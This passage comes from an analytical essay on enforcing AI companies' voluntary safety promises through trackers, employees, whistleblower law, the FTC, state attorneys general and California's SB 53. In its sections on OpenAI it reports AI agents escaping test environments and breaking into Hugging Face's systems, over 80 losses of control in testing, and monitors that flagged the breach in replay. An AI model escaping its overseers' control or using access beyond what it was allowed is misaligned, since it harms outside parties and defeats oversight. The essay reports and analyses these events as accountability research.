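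Specialists are especially useful for noticing missed deadlines, because companies don't announce them and general reporters are unlikely to be tracking the dates. The Midas Project was tracking xAI's deadline, which is why the lapse became news within days.

In the earlier formula, trackers raise p, the chance that a breach becomes known, but do little to raise L, what the company then loses. The eight signatories without frameworks could stay on METR's list of absentees all year because few of their customers or regulators were reading it. Wildeford argued similarly in Paris that the threat behind a voluntary promise works only if governments and the public are watching. The Gemini letter had more effect than most trackers do because PauseAI's volunteers emailed their own representatives, and Google had more reason to respond to them than to a spreadsheet.

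Trackers have also been better at checking what companies publish than what they do. METR's count for March 2025 included xAI, which had published only its draft, and the total alone didn't show this. Stein-Perlman complained that nobody read the frameworks and that nobody checked whether companies followed them. The first complaint is now largely out of date, but the second still mostly holds because the evidence is inside the companies.

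### The cases that never become stories

Nearly all of these cases began with a breach that outsiders could see, so they are not a fair sample of broken promises. Campaigners also choose which companies to target. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London. Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, but no comparable group of politicians wrote to Meta.

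Companies that make more promises give critics more chances to find a broken one. Suppose Northmere makes twenty promises that outsiders can check and breaks two, while a rival makes two and breaks one. Northmere has kept 90 per cent of its promises and the rival only half, but Northmere gets twice as many bad headlines. A reader who judged the companies by press coverage would prefer the rival, and Northmere's lawyers would have a good argument for promising less next time. Critics can reduce this problem by reporting what each company has refused to promise alongside the promises it has broken.

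Selection can also hide successes. If a company finishes a safety report on time because its staff expect a call from Fortune, no story appears. The published cases therefore cannot show how often the prospect of exposure makes a company keep its promises.

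## What can employees do with a published promise?

Journalists and campaigners mostly catch breaches that anyone could see, such as a missing report. Employees can catch breaches hidden from outsiders. For example, Northmere's outside laboratory might never learn that it had received a weaker model, but the engineer who sent it would know.

Employees can also hurt a company more than most critics can. Few people know how to train or test the most capable models, and rivals compete to hire them. Some joined partly because of the company's safety promises, so a broken promise gives them a reason to leave. Employees can make a breach more likely to become public and more damaging to the company when it does.

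Employees depend on the company they are judging. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's definition of accountability to AI governance and asks whether the forum is independent and has ever enforced anything. As a forum, employees are not very independent. Many hold shares in the company, which may lose value if a scandal breaks or a launch slips. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell outsiders. In a field with only a few leading employers, someone known for going public may also find it hard to get another job.

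### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment team. Most of that team joined the new one. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

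Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had received far less than the promised 20 per cent, through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had ever defined how to count the 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

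The pledge gave a figure and a period, which made it more precise than most safety promises, but these readings of it differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. On the second reading, it owed the team 5 units a year. On the third, it owed almost nothing until the summer of 2026, and nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. The pledge also counted only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more.

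Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune published its report a few days later.

Research leaders often complain about their budgets, and without the pledge Leike's complaint might have sounded like one more. The pledge turned it into evidence that OpenAI had not kept its word, but only after the team's leaders had left. By then the team had been short of resources for months, and outsiders had no way of seeing it.

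Later that month, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Sam Altman, the chief executive. In July, five senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said the year before.

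The new version of the promise was no longer based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it could amount to far more. But it also no longer reserved the computing power for research on superintelligent AI, and "safety efforts" might include filtering a chatbot's answers. OpenAI did not bring back the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let anyone check whether it kept either version.

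### The price of speaking

In May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike resigned, employees won a much clearer victory over the terms on which they could leave. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the law gave him little protection but that OpenAI backed down once the press covered the dispute. It released former employees from the agreements and dropped the provisions that let it cancel their shares.

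OpenAI probably gave way on its threat to cancel shares, and not on computing power, because it had little to lose. Altman said the company had never cancelled anyone's shares, so it gave up only the threat. Keeping the threat would have made hiring harder, since everyone OpenAI wanted to hire would expect to own shares and to leave one day. Reporters could also read the agreement, whereas they had to rely on anonymous sources about the computing budget.

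In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

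The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. These promises would also have been voluntary, with the same weakness as the ones they were meant to protect. If a company broke them and fired an employee for speaking out, the employee could accuse it of hypocrisy but would still have lost the job.

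### Warnings inside OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026, reprinted in Business Standard) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures.

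OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took safety reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but needed to improve its safety work faster. A later test suggests the employees had a point. On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the Hugging Face incident (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company built those monitors knowing what had happened, so the result probably overstates how well they would have worked, but it is still hard to argue that closer monitoring would have been useless.

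An employee's email warning that monitoring is inadequate expresses a judgement, which executives can weigh against a launch date. If the company had published a promise to monitor every test, the same email would have reported a breach, and executives who replied by citing the schedule would have effectively admitted to it.

Three other OpenAI employees did invoke a public promise, but only after they were fired. On 12 September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company a great idea and committed OpenAI to expanding their access. On 29 September OpenAI signed the White House's new accord, which also calls for outside evaluators. Two days later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident.

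Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the committee formed in 2024. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they first asked the company to keep Altman's promise and not to use their dismissal as an excuse for dropping it. They posted the letter on a Thursday, and by Friday OpenAI had publicly replied that it still intended to bring in outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That reply will make it more embarrassing for OpenAI to back out, but it did not give any evaluator access.

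The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes.

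In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The firings don't necessarily contradict the promise, because a company can sincerely want evaluators to have access and still insist that the information pass through approved channels. But then it needs to tell its staff what those channels are. The three said that internal policies were still developing during the investigation and asked OpenAI to write the rules down. Until it does, a cautious employee will tell evaluators as little as possible, and evaluators' access will be less useful than Altman's promise suggested.

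On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked why OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter had left out the two employees' warnings. Legislators had learned only through a leak that the reply was incomplete.

Employees have drawn more attention when they acted together or resigned publicly. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for a way to slow the most advanced development. Acting in such numbers also makes it much harder for a company to fire them than if only three had signed. In September, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public letter that drew over 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's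 *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Neither action depended on showing that a company had broken a particular promise.

### What California protects

Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has given some of these employees legal protection. Frontier developers may not prevent "covered employees" from making certain reports or punish them for doing so. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that the limits of this category are unclear. The protection applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

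A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may also report violations of the AI law itself, and the Institute for Law & AI considers all of a developer's employees protected when they do so, whatever their job.

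A published framework helps with this second route. Because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a violation. Suppose Northmere is large enough for the law to apply and has promised in its framework that an outside laboratory will test the same model the company releases. The engineer who sent the laboratory a weaker model can show the breach by comparing that promise with the shipping record. Without the promise, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the switch created a catastrophic danger, and would also have to hold the right sort of job.

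But the company writes the framework. If Northmere had said only that it "may" send the laboratory its release model, the engineer would have no violation to report. Vague wording protects a company from its staff as well as from outside critics, and whenever a revision removes a firm commitment, employees lose a subject they can safely speak about.

The law also protects only reports made to certain recipients. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Even if Korbak's account is entirely right, these provisions would probably not have protected what he told METR.

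Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company updates the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it gives its officers and directors, except any accused in a report, a summary of reports and responses. A warning sent this way is harder for a few executives to suppress than an email because the board should see it within about three months, though that may be too late if the company releases the model before then.

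Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments had narrowed which employees the law protects. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version covered any employee who reported a critical risk or a misleading statement about how the company managed one. Misleading statements can still count as violations, so the narrowing matters most for employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that involves no violation.

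Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they have to show why the company acted. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will notice. They prefer a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, which was still a proposal when they wrote in August. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without California's threshold of 50 casualties.

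### Hiring the critics

Promises also affect who works at the company. Someone who joins because of a safety pledge might otherwise have worked for a watchdog or a regulator. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests companies' models from outside, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the displacement argument, a company that hires such people gains skills and reputations that its critics lose, and the confidentiality agreements keep the new hires quiet.

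These two careers do not fit that account very well. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety can catch up, and hundreds of OpenAI employees later signed a letter built around it. Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak helped METR with its part. Outsiders would have learned less about the incident without sympathetic people inside. Kokotajlo became a more effective critic after leaving because he had worked at OpenAI.

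The larger problem is that a broken promise may drive away the employees most likely to hold the company to it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then has fewer people willing to complain. Sutskever and Leike's departure got the broken pledge into the news, but it also removed two of the people best placed to demand the promised computing power.

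Threatening to resign also works only if the employee has somewhere better to go. Leike could move to Anthropic in 2024, when it still had a firm commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic and its main rivals have since weakened their pause commitments. A researcher who wants to leave over a broken promise can still find a job at another frontier developer, but will have more trouble finding a developer with a stronger promise.

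## Can regulators and attorneys general enforce a promise that no law required?

Even if a company has no duty to disclose its safety testing, it can break the law by making misleading claims about that testing. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. These officials can compel a company to answer, which reporters cannot do, and they are more independent of the company than its employees are.

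### What counts as deception

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The FTC does not have to show that a claim actually misled anyone, and a misleading implication counts as much as a false statement. Suppose Northmere advertises that an outside laboratory tests its models, but sends the laboratory a weaker version than the one on sale. The advertisement is misleading, even though the laboratory did test a model, because it implies that the laboratory tested the version on sale.

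The reasonable-consumer standard excludes puffery, such as a claim to be building AI for a brighter tomorrow, because no reasonable person relies on it. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Companies have often answered critics of their safety promises by pointing to a narrow reading of the wording. A journalist can only call that reading evasive, but the FTC can examine how customers understood the promise.

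Materiality is often easy to show because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material.

Motive is not an element of deception, so a company that sincerely believed a misleading claim has still deceived people. But intent can help the FTC's case. If a company meant to convey an implied claim, the FTC infers that the claim was material, since the company presumably expected it to influence customers. The FTC could use, for example, an email in which a Northmere manager wrote that hospitals would buy more if they thought outsiders had tested the model. A promise made to impress customers can therefore be easier to enforce than one made out of conviction and hardly advertised.

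### How privacy policies became enforceable

Privacy policies are the closest precedent. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog described how American websites began publishing them in the 1990s, mostly voluntarily and partly to show that the industry could regulate itself. Few laws specified what the policies should contain, but once a company had published one, the FTC could treat a breach as deception. One of the first cases, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages and had allegedly passed on members' details after promising not to.

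Nearly all the companies settled, typically agreeing to an order that lasted up to 20 years and often required regular outside assessments of their privacy practices. Solove and Hartzog argued that these settlements came to work as a body of law because lawyers studied them much like court decisions, though few judges had tested the FTC's reasoning.

Google's experience shows how the penalties build up. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had broken its privacy promises by using Gmail users' information to launch a social network, Buzz. It also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy programme for companies moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Google paid no fine but accepted a 20-year FTC order. The next year it paid $22.5 million over allegations that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser.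 Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a separate FTC order.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can turn a loose promise into an order that carries serious penalties if violated. The Safe Harbor allegation is a useful precedent for joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments, because companies joined that programme voluntarily but were not free to misrepresent their compliance with it.

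The FTC has applied deception law to safety claims about AI. In 2024 it alleged that Evolv Technologies had exaggerated how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons, including at school entrances. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's customers were institutions, so a developer that sells mainly to businesses cannot assume it is exempt from consumer protection law.

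Safety frameworks fit the precedent less well. When a website breaks its privacy policy, it usually harms the same people who read the promise. Evolv's scanners were likewise supposed to protect the schools that bought them. But a promise to contain a dangerous model protects people other than the company's customers. Hugging Face was harmed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but not because it had bought a product in reliance on OpenAI's assurances. A regulator would have to show that OpenAI's own customers cared how it tested its models internally. Some surely do, especially those who would be embarrassed to use a supplier that had hacked another company, but this is harder to prove than that Gmail users cared about the privacy of their contacts.

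Companies can also change safety promises more easily than privacy promises. In a 2004 case, the FTC called it unfair for Gateway Learning to apply a revised privacy policy to data it had already collected from customers under the old terms. A safety framework mostly governs models that do not exist yet, so a company that openly weakens it before training the next model has usually taken nothing from anyone who relied on the old version.

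### The FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026, a day after technology executives signed the White House's new accord on self-regulation, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) that the investigation had begun that summer. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents.

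On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about their contents therefore comes from one unnamed source.

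The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case. The agency would need to compare advertisements with technical records to decide whether a company misled its customers, but it wouldn't need the advertisements to find out how agents escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that the FTC was looking into allegations of both unfair and deceptive acts, so the agency may not have settled on a legal theory.

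The FTC has not said which statements it is examining, or whether they include safety frameworks and the White House or Seoul commitments. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and it may close the investigation without doing so.

### What the states allege

State attorneys general have moved faster. In mid-October, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most coverage was about harm. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reported allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or kill themselves.

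According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while the company was undermining safety in pursuit of profit.

These claims require different evidence. To prove harm, a state will usually have to connect the chatbot's answers to what happened to particular people, which is difficult when someone was already ill or in distress. For a claim about misleading statements, it can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did, without proving that better testing would have saved anyone. Only this second kind of claim depends on OpenAI having said something, so a company that had never mentioned safety testing could still face the claims about harm.

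OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and that it wanted policies that covered the whole industry. Many of the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is much safer.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office, Uthmeier accused the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Under an allegation like this, warnings that executives ignored become evidence. An employee's email cannot force a company to delay a launch, but an attorney general can later use it to show that the company had been warned of a risk when it advertised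 the product.

#### California's lawsuit

The case most closely tied to promises about developing AI safely came from California. By the end of September, Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

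In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments they could not break out of. He calls these assurances misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

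OpenAI chose to describe its testing as secure, and the state's attorney general is now using that description in court to try to hold it accountable. The complaints about the White House and Seoul commitments have not led to formal proceedings.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. The first covers business practices likely to deceive the public and, like the federal law, does not require proof of bad intent. The second covers conduct that endangers the community, whether or not the company said anything about it, so it helps address the attacks by OpenAI's agents on people who were not its customers.

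Penalties for deception can be large because California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. OpenAI has far more customers than there were surgeons and patients in that case, but the state would have to show how many customers received misleading statements about testing.

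According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A legal power to demand records is less useful if the company can spend months disputing what it has to hand over.

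Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does little to answer the deception claim. If every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, a company has more reason to be careful about telling customers that its tests are secure.

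### When the law makes a company follow its own rules

Under deception law, an attorney general has to establish what consumers understood and whether it mattered to them. California's Senate Bill 53 removes both steps for large frontier developers, because the state needs to show only that a company did not do what it promised in its framework.

California had used this approach before, in its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003. The law required commercial websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, and made it unlawful to break that policy knowingly or through serious carelessness. It left companies to decide most of what they promised.

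Senate Bill 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Good faith therefore matters more under this law than in FTC cases. The exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company can breach that duty even when it acts in good faith.

Under the law, companies can revise their frameworks even shortly before a rule would apply. A developer that makes a material change only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

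#### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken Senate Bill 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation depends almost entirely on comparing documents.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, with particular safeguards for each tier.

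OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. Their safety reports did not assign a tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project counted each release as a violation. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the companies that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that they then had to follow them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices met legal requirements. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so labelling the same danger with a tier would have told few readers anything more.

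That reply is reasonable for hacking but not for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger, so no equivalent rating exists. The omission is hard to dismiss as a technicality because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company that summer.

OpenAI could argue that it promised only to assign the tiers, not to publish them, and that it did assign them internally. But Senate Bill 53 separately requires large developers, when they deploy a new model, to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. OpenAI has a better argument about the June preview, which might not count as a deployment under this requirement because OpenAI limited it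 to trusted partners. On the published evidence, the allegation looks strong for two releases and arguable for the third, though only a court or the attorney general can settle it.

OpenAI could be fined up to $1 million per violation, or at most $3 million for three violations. If the state counted each missing tier separately, the three releases would amount to twelve violations and a maximum fine of $12 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour, so it took in $12 million about every eight hours.

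A fine that small will not change a decision about whether to release a leading model, but it might be enough to make a company fill in a table, because assigning and publishing twelve tiers takes very little work. The law is best suited to enforcing promises that are easy to keep, and a company that breaks one was probably careless or thought nobody would check.

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, and that this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous"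 and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the report it released with the model.

If a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its framework meant, its duty to follow the framework is much weaker. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the FTC holds companies to the misleading reading of an ambiguous claim. Senate Bill 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, though a court could adopt one if a case raised the issue.

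Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have brought a claim under Senate Bill 53. The caption of his November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute instead. One possible reason is that these older laws allow larger total penalties and a broader range of court orders. They also fit an attack that happened during testing better than Senate Bill 53 does, since that law mostly covers frameworks, reports and releases.

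#### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which large developers can still afford.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to Northmere's records could find out which model it sent to the laboratory, which a reader could not learn from its published framework. As with Responsible Care, much will depend on whether the auditors examine results or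 only procedures.

The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign. Signing is one way to show compliance with duties the EU's AI Act already imposes, so a company that refuses must prove compliance another way. Signatories must assess the same four dangers as OpenAI's framework and define risk tiers for them. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $13 billion, 3 per cent is about $390 million, more than 30 times the highest figure for the missing tiers in California.

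### OpenAI's founding mission

OpenAI's 2015 founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity was one of the vaguest, but it gave state officials more influence over a frontier developer than any other promise did. A customer who sued over it would probably lose, for the same reason as a customer who sued over the Northmere founder's promise to put humanity first. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit's mission also legally limits what it may do with its assets. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee compliance with that limit.

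OpenAI needed their cooperation when it decided to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. Its December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped that part. In October 2025 the Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection to the revised plan, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

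Under these terms, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On matters of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

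No journalist or employee had obtained anything like this from a frontier developer, and no safety framework had produced it. The attorneys general did not need to prove a specific breach of the mission, because they could withhold their agreement to something OpenAI wanted. This was an unusually strong case of the fourth condition for a binding promise, which is that the company needs its audience.

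Critics thought the officials had settled for too little. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* records campaigners' demand that Bonta stop more than $300 billion in charitable assets from enriching investors. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked him to reopen the deal, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The coalition argued that the terms did not adequately protect the mission.

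Bonta's own lawsuit gives the critics some support. Thirteen months after signing the memorandum, he sued both the foundation and the business, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the terms he negotiated did not change that culture quickly enough. The committee's most striking power also concerns releases, while the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. Still, a foundation that controls the business can help a court that wants to order changes, because the foundation's directors are already supposed to put the mission first.

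Attorneys general have fewer legal grounds to act against other frontier developers. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and they may not want to if the company is neglecting safety to make money.

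### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

If regulators punish companies for breaking promises, company lawyers may delete the promises. Suppose Northmere's pledge to publish an outside laboratory's report within thirty days wins it $12 million of business a year, while a vague statement about working with experts would win $9 million. Without enforcement, Northmere prefers the precise pledge. With enforcement, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a report will be late and that Northmere will have to pay $25 million in fines and legal fees. The expected cost is $5 million a year, which reduces the value of the precise pledge to $7 million, so Northmere switches to the vague one.

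Defenders of enforcement reply that the law can set minimum requirements for what promises contain. If every large developer had to name a deadline for publishing its test reports, Northmere could no longer leave the timing vague, though it could still choose ninety days instead of thirty. Such a minimum prevents silence and vagueness better than it prevents weak promises, and it works only if the law requires something definite. Senate Bill 53 lets a company describe its approach to outside testing in indefinite terms, by writing that it considers outside testing where appropriate.

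Many companies protected themselves with long privacy policies that reserved broad rights to use people's data. The FTC responded partly by looking beyond the text. In 2009 it alleged that Sears had deceived customers who installed software that tracked almost everything they did online, even though Sears had disclosed the tracking deep in a licence agreement. The FTC also used Section 5's separate ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2005 the FTC used this ban against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club for poor data security, without relying on a broken promise.

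Liability for harm weakens the incentive to avoid making promises, because a company cannot escape it by promising less. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI and the eight states' claims about dangerous advice could have this effect if they succeed. A company facing such claims may even want a precise safety framework to show a court that it took reasonable care.

When OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that its Preparedness Framework included internal practices that went beyond current legal requirements, while the new document focused on specific regulatory obligations. This separation is what we would expect if the objection is right, since a company's lawyers will want its legally enforceable document to promise no more than the law requires. But the separation may not fully protect OpenAI, because customers can rely on either document and deception law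 applies to both.

But the framework OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators also contains a promise that its voluntary document lacks. In it, OpenAI first committed to rating models for loss of control, and the Midas Project could complain about the missing ratings only because of that commitment. California's law would let OpenAI remove it if the company gave its reasons, but the European code would not, because it specifically requires signatories to assess loss of control.

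## Can private lawsuits turn safety promises into liability?

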